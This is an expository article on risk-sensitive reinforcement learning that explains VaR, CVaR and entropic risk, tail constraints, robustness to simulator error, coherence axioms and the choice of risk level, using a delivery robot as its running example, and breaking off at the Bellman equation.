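# Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Agents Deployed in the Real World: Motivations and Open Challenges

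## What reinforcement learning agents optimize and how tail risk is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Standard training favours the behaviour that earns the most reward on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives rare bad outcomes more weight than they have in that average. The change hardly matters in a video game, where losing a round does no harm. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) names medical treatment, finance and transportation among the fields where the average alone is a poor guide to what people need from the agent.

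### A delivery robot

For a robot that delivers parcels from a shop to nearby addresses, the *state* is its situation at a given moment, including its position, its battery charge and the people around it. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as driving forward, turning or stopping. After each action the world moves to a new state, partly by chance (a door opens, a child runs out), and the agent (the robot) receives a *reward*, a number that the designers chose in advance. The reward might be 15 for a completed delivery, −1 for every minute on the way and −100 for hitting someone. This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

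A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes, and training consists of adjusting that rule. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here from the shop to the customer's door. The *return*, R, is the total reward collected in an episode, so a nine-minute trip without incident has a return of 15 − 9 = 6. (Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The robot's trips are short enough to leave this out.)

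The same policy produces different returns on different days, because the street is never quite the same. Each policy therefore has a whole distribution of returns, and the standard objective uses one feature of it, the mean:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R^\pi]$$

An agent trained this way is *risk-neutral*. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses two lotteries to illustrate what this leaves out. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have an expected value of 50, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, but most people take the certain 50.

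### How a mean can hide a tail

Designers often measure safety separately from reward. Each episode then has both a return and a cost, C, which adds up undesirable events. For the robot, C might increase by one unit for every second spent too close to a pedestrian. Designers usually require the mean cost to stay under a limit.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a small example of how little this requirement can guarantee. The budget is 25, and a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget, but the average over the worst 10% of episodes is 100, four times the budget. Another policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode never exceeds the budget, but it has the same mean, so the mean alone cannot distinguish the two.

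*Tail risk* is the chance and severity of the rare worst outcomes. Training an agent to reduce it, or even reporting it, requires a *risk measure*, a formula that turns the whole distribution of outcomes into one number.

### Four risk measures

The measures rank the following three routes for the robot differently. The pavement takes nine minutes and nothing goes wrong, so the return is always 6. A crowded courtyard takes three minutes, for a return of 12, except in the 5% of episodes when the robot hits someone and the return is −88. A detour past a hotel takes thirteen minutes, for a return of 2, except in the 5% of episodes when the robot picks up an extra job worth 100 and the return is 102.

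| | Pavement | Courtyard | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Variance | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 6 | −38 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.01 | 6 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

*Variance* is the mean squared distance of the return from its mean, E[(R − E[R])²]. A common objective is to maximize the mean minus some multiple of the variance. But variance does not distinguish returns above the mean from returns below it. The courtyard and the hotel detour have the same mean and variance, although the rare event is an injury on one route and a windfall on the other.

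*Value at risk* (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst α fraction, where the risk level α is a number such as 0.1 or 0.05. For returns,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\},$$

the smallest x such that at least a fraction α of episodes return x or less. In the courtyard collisions fill only 5% of episodes, so the edge of the worst 10% already lies among the successful trips and VaR is 12. An agent that maximized VaR at this level would choose the courtyard over both safer routes.

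VaR depends on where the tail begins and is unaffected by the size of losses further out. Suppose a policy has a 4% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 5%, its VaR is zero. If the loss grows to 10,000, VaR is still zero, although the mean loss rises from 4 to 400. The VaR of combined risks can also exceed the sum of their individual VaRs. With the smaller loss, two robots that run this 4% risk independently each have a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one has an accident is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is 100. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists this as a fault of VaR, along with the difficulty of optimizing it from simulated scenarios. VaR is suitable when all failures are equally bad, because only their probability then needs to be controlled. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement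 Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend it where failure is a single well-defined event, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which finance also calls expected shortfall, is the average outcome within the worst α fraction. In the courtyard the worst 10% of episodes consists half of collisions and half of ordinary trips, so CVaR is the average of −88 and 12, which is −38. For the growing loss at α = 5%, CVaR goes from 80 to 8,000. The definition that most learning methods build on looks less natural:

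$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_b \left\{ b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} E[(b-R)^+] \right\}$$

Here (b − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return R falls short of a threshold b, or zero if it does not, and "sup" means choosing the b that makes the expression largest. That b is the VaR, which is 12 in the courtyard example with α = 0.1. The expected shortfall below 12 is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the expression equals 12 − 5/0.1 = −38. Thresholds of 0 and 20 give lower values, −44 and −110.

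Rockafellar and Uryasev derived this formula in a mirror-image version for losses. Computing CVaR directly from its definition requires first finding the edge of the tail, which moves whenever the decision changes. The formula replaces that step with a search over one extra number, b, which is easy because the expression has a single peak. The formula also works on a list of sampled outcomes, and a learning agent can adjust b along with its policy.

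The level α sets the degree of caution. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) points out that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α shrinks towards zero. The paper also gives a second reason to use CVaR, which is that maximizing it amounts to guarding against a certain kind of error in the agent's model of the world. Returns above the tail have no effect on CVaR, so at α = 0.1 two policies with the same worst tenth of returns score the same, even if one does much better the rest of the time. And because CVaR averages the returns within the tail, several harmless runs can offset one catastrophe.

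*Entropic risk* involves no cut-off. It weights every outcome exponentially:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log E[e^{\beta R}]$$

With β negative, the exponential is largest for the lowest returns, so these dominate the average. The result is the guaranteed return that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble. For small β it is close to

$$E[R] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

the mean with a penalty for variance. The exact formula also takes in the lopsidedness of the distribution and all its higher moments, which is why the table separates the courtyard from the hotel. At β = −0.01 the approximation gives 4.6 for both routes, while the true values are 3.8 and 5.2.

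Choosing β for entropic risk is often difficult, as Chow and colleagues remark. A hospital or an insurer can understand "the worst 10% of episodes" but not "β = −0.01". The choice can also change which route is best for the robot. At β = −0.003, the courtyard is worth 6.2 and beats the pavement again. The right value also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying β by ten. CVaR does not have this problem.

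The choice of risk measure matters little when outcomes are normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that when an investor must reach a fixed expected return and losses are normally distributed, minimizing variance, VaR or CVaR (at confidence levels of 50% or more) leads to the same portfolio. The choice becomes important when the distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes, as it does for a robot that nearly always operates safely but occasionally hurts someone.

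All four formulas are applied here to the total return of an episode, an approach called *static risk*. *Nested risk* reapplies a risk measure at every step and can favour different policies.

### Objectives and constraints

A risk measure can enter training as the thing to maximize or as a limit to respect. In a risk-sensitive objective it takes the place of the mean. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) states the general form as

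$$\max_\pi \; \rho(R^\pi),$$

where ρ is the chosen measure. Everything the designers care about must then be inside the return, at a price. This is a real limitation. If they had priced a collision at −10 instead of −100, the courtyard's CVaR would be 7 against the pavement's 6, and the cautious agent would take the courtyard after all. No risk measure repairs a reward that makes injuries cheap.

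*Constrained reinforcement learning* avoids the exchange rate between parcels and injuries by keeping cost separate and giving it a budget d:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C^\pi] \le d$$

This is a constraint on expected cost, and the 90-and-10 policy satisfies it. Many training methods enforce it with a penalty whose weight rises while the mean cost is above budget and falls while it is below. The weight responds only to the mean, so these methods penalize two policies with the same mean cost equally, even if their tails are very different.

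A constraint on tail cost replaces the limit with CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if it meets this limit at α = 0.1, and they estimate CVaR by averaging the ten most costly of 100 test episodes. For the same budget, this is stricter than limiting average cost, because the average of the worst episodes is never below the average of all of them. It still doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. If 99 episodes cost nothing and one costs 200, the worst ten average 20 and the policy passes with a budget of 25. Where no single overrun is tolerable, engineers often use a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that cost exceeds some threshold and is equivalent to a constraint on VaR.

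Constraints are easier to discuss with the people affected. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traffic controller that must keep delays under an hour with 99% likelihood, a requirement that is much easier to argue about than a value of β. However, a robot that never leaves the shop satisfies any limit on cost, so a cost figure means little unless the return is reported with it.

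### Signs and levels

Papers in this field use opposite conventions, and it is easy to read a result backwards. For a return R, higher is better, the worst α fraction is the lowest one, and a cautious agent wants CVaR to be high. For a cost C, lower is better, the worst fraction is the highest one, and the agent wants CVaR to be low. The formula for costs is the reflection of the one for returns:

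$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_b \left\{ b + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} E[(C-b)^+] \right\}$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev, like Chow and colleagues, label the tail by the confidence level rather than the tail probability α, so their "0.95" is α = 0.05. Wang and colleagues write τ for α. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report the CVaR of a reward as a loss, which reverses the sign.

Sign conventions vary most for entropic risk. In the formula (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], a negative β is risk-averse when R is a return. Prashanth and Fu apply the same formula to costs, so a positive β is risk-averse. Mortensen and Talebi use returns but insert minus signs to make a positive β risk-averse, and they note that the literature has no consensus on the convention.

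### Origins

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the combination of risk aversion with sequential decisions to Ronald Howard and James Matheson's 1972 paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Harry Markowitz had already proposed weighing mean against variance for investments in 1952. Howard and Matheson used the exponential criterion, now called entropic risk, and gave procedures for finding the best policy when the probabilities are known. The field takes its name from their title, and some authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean the exponential criterion alone. In 2001 and 2002, Vivek Borkar applied that criterion to agents that learn from experience. CVaR entered reinforcement learning separately, from the finance literature, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to optimize CVaR exactly in a Markov decision process, but such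 methods could handle only fairly small problems. Between 2010 and 2015, several groups, including those of Tetsuro Morimura, Marek Petrik and Aviv Tamar, developed methods that learn from sampled episodes instead, and Chow and colleagues extended the approach to constraints on CVaR. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) returns to the older criterion, exponential utility, because it considers CVaR notoriously difficult to optimize over a sequence of decisions.

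## Theoretical arguments for weighting the worst outcomes

The theoretical case for weighting bad outcomes more heavily rests mainly on how deployment differs from simulation. A wrecked robot does not reappear at the start, the same policy runs many thousands of times, and the real street differs from the simulated one. Most people's dislike of gambles is a weaker argument because it is a preference that a company with ten thousand delivery robots may not share.

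### Losses that carry over

A simulator resets after every failure, so training treats episodes as independent. In the real world, damage from one episode carries over to the next. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a repeated bet to show how much this can matter. A player starts with 100 and stakes all of their wealth on a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% and tails subtracts 40%. One round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 on average, so expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × 1.05^T, and a risk-neutral agent stakes as much as it can.

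A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, though, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is about 13,000, but the median player has about 0.5 left and only 14% of players are ahead. The mean comes almost entirely from a few players who get a great many heads. This bet is not *ergodic*, which means that the average over time for one agent does not equal the average over many agents at one moment.

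Staking less helps. If the player bets a fraction f of current wealth, the long-run growth rate per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 0.5f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - 0.4f).$$

Typical wealth grows fastest at f = 1/4, by about 0.6% a round, and shrinks for any f above 1/2, but expected wealth keeps rising with f up to f = 1. Maximizing the average logarithm of wealth is the rule John Kelly proposed for gamblers in 1956. It is risk-averse because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

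Learning algorithms do not avoid the trap on their own. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on this bet. Its policies did better than staking everything but still ended below the initial 100. It learned to win once the researchers applied a transformation, estimated from data, that made the rewards' average over players agree with their average over time. *Beyond expected value* (2025) describes another fix, an objective that combines the expected reward with an estimate of the long-run growth rate. So far researchers have tried these methods only on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, and nobody has a good measure of how closely a given real task resembles the bet. An investment fund resembles it closely, but parcel delivery mostly does not, since today's income does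 not scale with yesterday's.

A simpler kind of carry-over occurs when the agent is destroyed. Baumann and colleagues describe another delivery robot, which earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it lasts about 100 trips on average, while one that takes the safe route continues indefinitely. From the 23rd trip onwards, the safe route has the higher expected total.

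That last comparison is between two means, so it doesn't involve risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent would also take the safe route if its return covered the robot's whole working life. Often it doesn't, because the designers end the episode at the customer's door or discount the future. With a discount factor below about 0.92 per trip, the direct route again has the higher expected return. Part of the apparent argument for caution is therefore an argument for a longer horizon. There is still a separate argument for caution where losses compound, as in the bet, and where the agent could destroy something that no return can replace, such as a life.

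### Rare failures in many runs

If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on each run, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is about 63%. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make ten trips a day completes that many runs in a day. A test campaign of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, so the first one will probably happen in public use.

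This arithmetic alone does not justify a risk-sensitive objective, because the expected number of failures grows in proportion to the number of runs, and a mean that penalises each failure correctly already includes it. Scale changes the objective when the first failure does far more harm than later ones, for example because a regulator then grounds every robot. The operator then needs to control the chance of any failure. Keeping that chance below 1% over 10,000 runs requires a failure rate of about one in a million per run.

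Scale also affects which risk level to use. A failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes makes up only a thousandth of the worst 10% of episodes. If it lowers an otherwise constant return by 1,000, the mean falls by 0.1 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 falls by 1. CVaR falls by the full 1,000 only when α is 0.0001 or smaller. An operator who reports on "the worst 10%" may therefore be describing mostly ordinary bad episodes.

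### Errors in the simulator

An agent trained in simulation learns the simulator's probabilities. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner et al., 2023) counts the mismatch between training and test conditions as a source of risk, alongside the randomness of the environment and of the policy. CVaR offers some protection against this mismatch, and the amount can be stated exactly.

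Suppose the simulator gives the return x_i a probability p_i, and the designers fear that any outcome may really be up to 1/α times as likely. Imagine an opponent who picks the true probabilities q_i within that limit, so as to make the expected return as low as possible. The opponent raises the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Every outcome raised this way has 1/α times its old probability, so together these outcomes had probability α in the simulator. (The last one may count only in part.) They are the worst α fraction, and the expected return under the opponent's probabilities is their average. That is CVaR:

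$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\; \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}$$

This is the *dual form* of CVaR. The threshold formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev derived leads to the same place. For any threshold b and any q that the opponent may choose,

$$E_q[R] \;\ge\; b - E_q[(b-R)^+] \;\ge\; b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}E_p[(b-R)^+].$$

The first step holds because R is never less than b minus its shortfall below b. The second holds because no probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/α. When b is chosen to maximize the right-hand side, that side equals CVaR, so the true mean is at least CVaR for any error within the limit.

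Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −40 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 7.5. At α = 0.1, the opponent may multiply the chance of the bad outcome by ten, to 0.5, which lowers the expected return to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15. Averaging the worst 10% of episodes, half of them at −40 and half at 10, also gives −15. A designer who trusts the simulator completely can interpret this number as reflecting aversion to bad luck, while one who doesn't can interpret it as the ordinary mean in a world where the bad outcome is ten times as common.

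*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) states the dual form for rewards, as here, and proves that a popular planning method built on it can miss the best policy, although the dual form itself is correct. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the dual form to sequences of decisions. The opponent may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any path must stay within 1/α. If α = 0.1 and the opponent uses the whole factor of ten on a burst tyre at the first junction, every later step must follow the simulator's own probabilities. Applying the limit to each step separately would be much more pessimistic, because the worst could then happen every time.

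### What the protection leaves out

Because q_i ≤ p_i/α, an outcome with p_i = 0 also has q_i = 0, however small α is. Ni and Lai (2024) note this for their own extension of CVaR in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. If no simulated child ever runs into the road, an agent will not prepare for one, whether it is trained at α = 0.1 or α = 0.0001. Engineers have to include the child in the simulator, at some small probability, before any risk measure can give that outcome weight.

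CVaR also fails to cover other errors. The opponent can change the probabilities of outcomes but not their size, so a collision with a true penalty of 400 and a simulated penalty of 40 still counts as 40. The factor 1/α is the same for every outcome, although engineers may know the brakes very well and the pedestrians hardly at all. A true probability can also exceed the limit this factor sets. If designers want aversion to bad luck at level α and expect a further error in the probabilities of up to a factor K, Ni and Lai show that the stricter level α/K covers both. With K = 2 in the worked example, the level drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and the CVaR from −15 to −40.

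A model with the wrong form can still lead to a workable policy, as long as it gives every real outcome some probability. Mannor (2019), in *Risk and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of deciding when to exercise a stock option. The stock's real price tends to drift back towards its average, but the model assumes that the chances of a rise or fall are the same at every price, and no choice of parameters fixes this. A policy that guards against a range of probabilities can still work if the real ones lie inside the range.

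When a simulator misses dangers, one response is to change the agent's instruction instead of its risk measure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare "never enter an unsafe state" with a rule against entering any state from which an unsafe one is quickly reachable. They expect the broader rule to work better when a flawed simulator understates the risk. A robot that keeps its distance from parked vans needs to know that children could step out from behind them, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often they do.

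### Chance and ignorance

The dual form uses the same formula for bad luck and model error, which is convenient but hides a difference between them. Rigter's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance in the world itself, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the world well enough. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

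Engineers know that one robot fails on 5% of its runs. They think a second robot fails either never or on 10% of its runs, with even odds. On a single run, each has a 5% chance of failure, so every measure computed from the distribution of outcomes gives them the same score. Over 1,000 runs, the first robot fails about 50 times, while the second fails either about 100 times or not at all, because repetition evens out chance variation but not uncertainty about the failure rate itself. A few dozen careful trials would go a long way towards telling the engineers which rate the second robot has.

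Methods differ in whether they guard against uncertainty about the model or against chance. A *robust* method takes a set of plausible models and maximizes the expected return in the worst of them, which guards against choosing the wrong model but remains risk-neutral about chance within each one. A risk measure applied within a single trusted model guards only against chance. Rigter proposes covering both by applying CVaR to returns that vary with chance and with the agent's beliefs about the model. The agent can then also reduce its risk by learning which model is correct.

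When an agent's environment is unknown, choosing the policy with the best average performance across the possibilities can produce one that suits none of them. Baumann and colleagues imagine that their delivery robot may end up in a small town or a big city, where the danger from crowds is very different. The policy with the best average over the two places may be wrong for both. Making the robot more cautious is a poor solution, and it would be better to find out where the robot is.

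### The objection that harm belongs in the reward

Many reinforcement learning researchers would say that none of this requires a new objective. In their view, designers who care about injuries can give them a large negative reward and maximize expected reward as usual. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, quotes their view that a single numerical reward can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities".

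A theorem supports the objection. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility. The preferences must rank every pair of gambles (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and any third gamble C must be better than the same toss between B and C (independence). In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) add a fifth axiom about time. Roughly, adding the same experience before two futures must multiply the difference in their values by a fixed factor. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if an ordinary step-by-step reward, with suitable discounting,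 can express them.

CVaR violates independence, and this can change the agent's behavior in ways that matter. At α = 0.1, the agent prefers the pavement, with its steady return of 6, to the courtyard, where the robot hits someone on 5% of trips. Suppose we add a 10% chance that a thief takes the robot before it sets out, for a return of −100. Theft then makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so both routes have a CVaR of −100 and the agent is indifferent between them. The risk of theft is the same on both routes, yet it removes the agent's reason to avoid hitting pedestrians in the courtyard. Constraints on average cost have a similar flaw. A policy with a mean cost of 40 fails a budget of 25, but tossing a coin between it and a policy with zero cost passes, because the mean falls to 20.

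Entropic risk avoids this criticism because maximizing it is the same as maximizing an expected exponential utility. CVaR nearly avoids it too, since its threshold formula is also an expected utility when b is held fixed, with each unit of shortfall below b weighted by 1/α. But b changes with the policy's own tail, and in the example the thief lowers it to −100.

The objection is sound up to a point, but "putting it in the reward" requires more than raising the penalty for a collision. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Changing the per-step rewards therefore cannot turn the return into its logarithm, its exponential or any of the other standard risk-averse utilities. The proof covers all sequences,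 including ones that a particular environment rules out, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes get around this limit.

A risk-averse agent may need to remember the rewards it has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It cannot do this if it sees only its current state and that state does not record the first reward. Designers can fix this by adding the running total to the state. For a risk-averse utility, they can then give no reward until the end of the episode, when they give the utility of the total. This answers the theoretical objection, but it also means that the original reward was not enough on its own.

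A more practical reply is that the theorem starts from preferences someone already has, while an engineer has to choose a number for the reward and may get it wrong. Suppose a collision in the courtyard lowers the return by H, so the return there is 12 − H on 5% of trips and 12 otherwise. The mean is 12 − 0.05H, and a risk-neutral agent stays on the pavement only if H exceeds 120. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 12 − 0.5H, which keeps the agent on the pavement for any H above 12. If the correct H is above 120, the designers can set H ten times too low and still get the cautious choice. This is the factor 1/α again, since the expected harm depends only on the product of probability and size. The designers could also multiply H by ten themselves, but only for the harms they had thought to check, whereas CVaR applies the margin to any outcome in the tail.

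That margin is finite, and it is zero for a harm that the reward omits. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) also warn about the opposite habit, "cost function hacking", in which engineers keep adjusting penalties until the robot looks careful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single reward cannot express a goal whose parts people regard as incomparable, a difficulty that no adjustment removes. For example, someone who refuses to say how many parcels are worth a broken leg cannot supply a value for H.

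### The objection that a fleet averages out its losses

The other serious objection also concerns scale, cited earlier as a reason for caution. If an operator runs a policy a million times, good and bad luck cancel, and the operator receives the average return. Rigter accepts this reasoning for policies that run many times in the same environment, and he regards the expectation as sufficient for most applications.

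The calculation supports this if trips are independent. The courtyard route has a standard deviation of about 22 per trip, so the average over 10,000 trips has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The courtyard's mean is one point higher than the pavement's. The operator is therefore almost certain to get a higher average by sending every robot through the courtyard, but the robots will also hit about 500 people.

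The operator's gains do not compensate those 500. Pooling protects only those who share in the pool. In the repeated bet, if a thousand players combine their winnings after each round and divide them equally, each player gains about 5% a round. Without sharing, nearly all of them go broke even though the average return is high. Insurance can pay for a damaged fence, and perhaps for a broken arm, but health itself cannot be shared. Rigter gives a medical case in which an aggressive treatment has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority, and the patients who do well cannot give any of their health to those who are harmed. He suggests that a milder treatment may be preferable even if it is slightly worse for the majority, and that letting each patient choose would be better still.

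The cancelling also depends on independence, and robots that run the same software do not fail independently. If the returns of any two trips have correlation c, the variance of the average over n trips is

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as the fleet grows, so with c = 0.1, the standard deviation of the courtyard average never falls below about 7, however many robots the operator buys. Shared software, maps and suppliers all raise c, and the operating records of deployed fleets include stoppages that hit many vehicles at once. Ignorance also raises c, because an error in how the simulator models ice, for example, affects every car on the first cold morning.

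The pooling objection holds when losses are small, reversible, independent and borne by the party that collects the gains. A warehouse that sorts its own parcels, for example, should probably maximize average return.

### Axioms for a risk measure

Even if the worst outcomes deserve extra weight, designers still have to choose a formula. In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath listed four properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have. A measure with all four is called *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone applied the list to robots and added two more properties. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost before it goes out. The size of the deposit is the risk. The first four rows below are the coherence axioms, and all six apply to costs.

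| Axiom | What it requires | Measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot whose cost is at least as high in every situation is at least as risky | Mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c to the risk | None of those here |
| Positive homogeneity | Costs ten times as large mean a risk ten times as large | Mean-variance, entropic risk |
| Subadditivity | The risk of two robots together is at most the sum of their separate risks | Mean-variance, entropic risk, VaR |
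| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks simply add up | Mean-variance, entropic risk |
| Law invariance | The same distribution of costs means the same risk | None of those here |

(Majumdar and Pavone list mean-variance as failing translation invariance too. That looks like a slip, since a constant raises the mean by its own amount and leaves the variance alone.)

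Violating monotonicity is the hardest of these failures to defend. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first never costs more than the second, but it has a larger variance, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimizes this sum therefore picks the second controller.

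CVaR passes all six tests, as do its two extremes, the plain mean and the worst case. Every measure that passes all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The axioms therefore narrow the choice of formula a good deal, but they don't determine how cautious to be. They also connect with the argument about simulators, because every coherent measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of alternative probabilities.

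The axioms are open to question when applied to robots. Positive homogeneity is natural for a change of currency, but a loss ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad for an owner whom it bankrupts. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity means much for low-level control. A humanoid robot cannot separate the risk of leaning over from the risk of looking away, so it has nothing to diversify. Law invariance ignores who gets hurt. A route that always endangers the same street and a schedule that rotates the danger among twenty streets can have identical cost distributions, so no measure in this family can distinguish them. Defining risk as a deposit also requires putting a price on every injury, which was already the difficulty with rewards.

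### Choosing the level

Banking is the usual precedent for choosing a risk measure by regulation. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets the capital standards that national bank regulators adopt, decided in 2014 to replace VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR) in its guidelines on market risk. It moved from VaR at a 99% confidence level to expected shortfall at 97.5%, or α = 0.025. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so banks need noticeably more capital under the new rule only if their losses have longer tails.

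The banking precedent shows that a regulator can impose a tail measure on an entire industry, but the 2.5% threshold does not transfer to robots. About six trading days a year fall in a bank's worst 2.5%, which gives its supervisors data to check. A 1-in-10,000 robot failure makes up only 0.4% of that tail. Capital can also cover a trading loss in a way that it cannot cover an injury.

A very small α is not always the responsible choice. In the task that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −40 otherwise, CVaR equals 10 − 2.5/α for any α from 0.05 to 1. Staying in the garage gives a reward of 0. Once α drops below 0.25, the agent stays in the garage and gives up an average reward of 7.5 per run. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about a car whose only goal is never to crash. If the car takes people to hospital, staying in the garage also harms people, but crash statistics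 don't include that harm.

The effect of caution on average performance varies between experiments. Mannor reports that training a Tetris agent to maximize CVaR instead of the mean lowered its average score from 451 to 414 but raised its CVaR from 323 to 394, which looks like a fair trade for anyone who wants to avoid bad games. In six simulated navigation tasks, Markowitz and colleagues found that moderately pessimistic training, which gives extra weight to episodes that went badly, reduced accident penalties and also raised total reward. They attribute this to pessimistic training exploring more and continuing to work on the agent's weaknesses. The result is encouraging, but it was possible only because ordinary training had fallen short of the best possible mean. A perfectly trained agent would have to give up some average reward to be more cautious.

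Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in the application at hand, and they expect that regulators may one day prescribe approved measures. Learning from people leaves open whose judgments to use, since a self-driving car would learn different measures from a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb.

Ni and Lai's formula α/K suggests that different people should set its two terms. The factor K describes how wrong the simulator may be, a technical question that engineers should answer with evidence. The level α describes how much ordinary performance is worth giving up to soften the worst outcomes, and engineers have no special authority over that. A patient can sometimes set α with a doctor, but a pedestrian has no similar chance to discuss it before encountering a delivery robot, so the choice falls to whoever licenses the robot or, by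 default, to the company that built it.

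## Mathematical results on planning for the worst outcomes

After an operator chooses CVaR and a level α, the agent still has to find a policy that maximizes it. For the average return, Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s reduces this search to a series of one-step decisions, and most of reinforcement learning is based on it. The equation does not hold for the static CVaR of an episode's return. Researchers have tried several fixes, and a popular one turned out in 2023 to be wrong.

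### The Bellman equation

Write V(s) for the highest expected return that the agent can still collect from state s onwards. The Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a E[r + V(s')],$$

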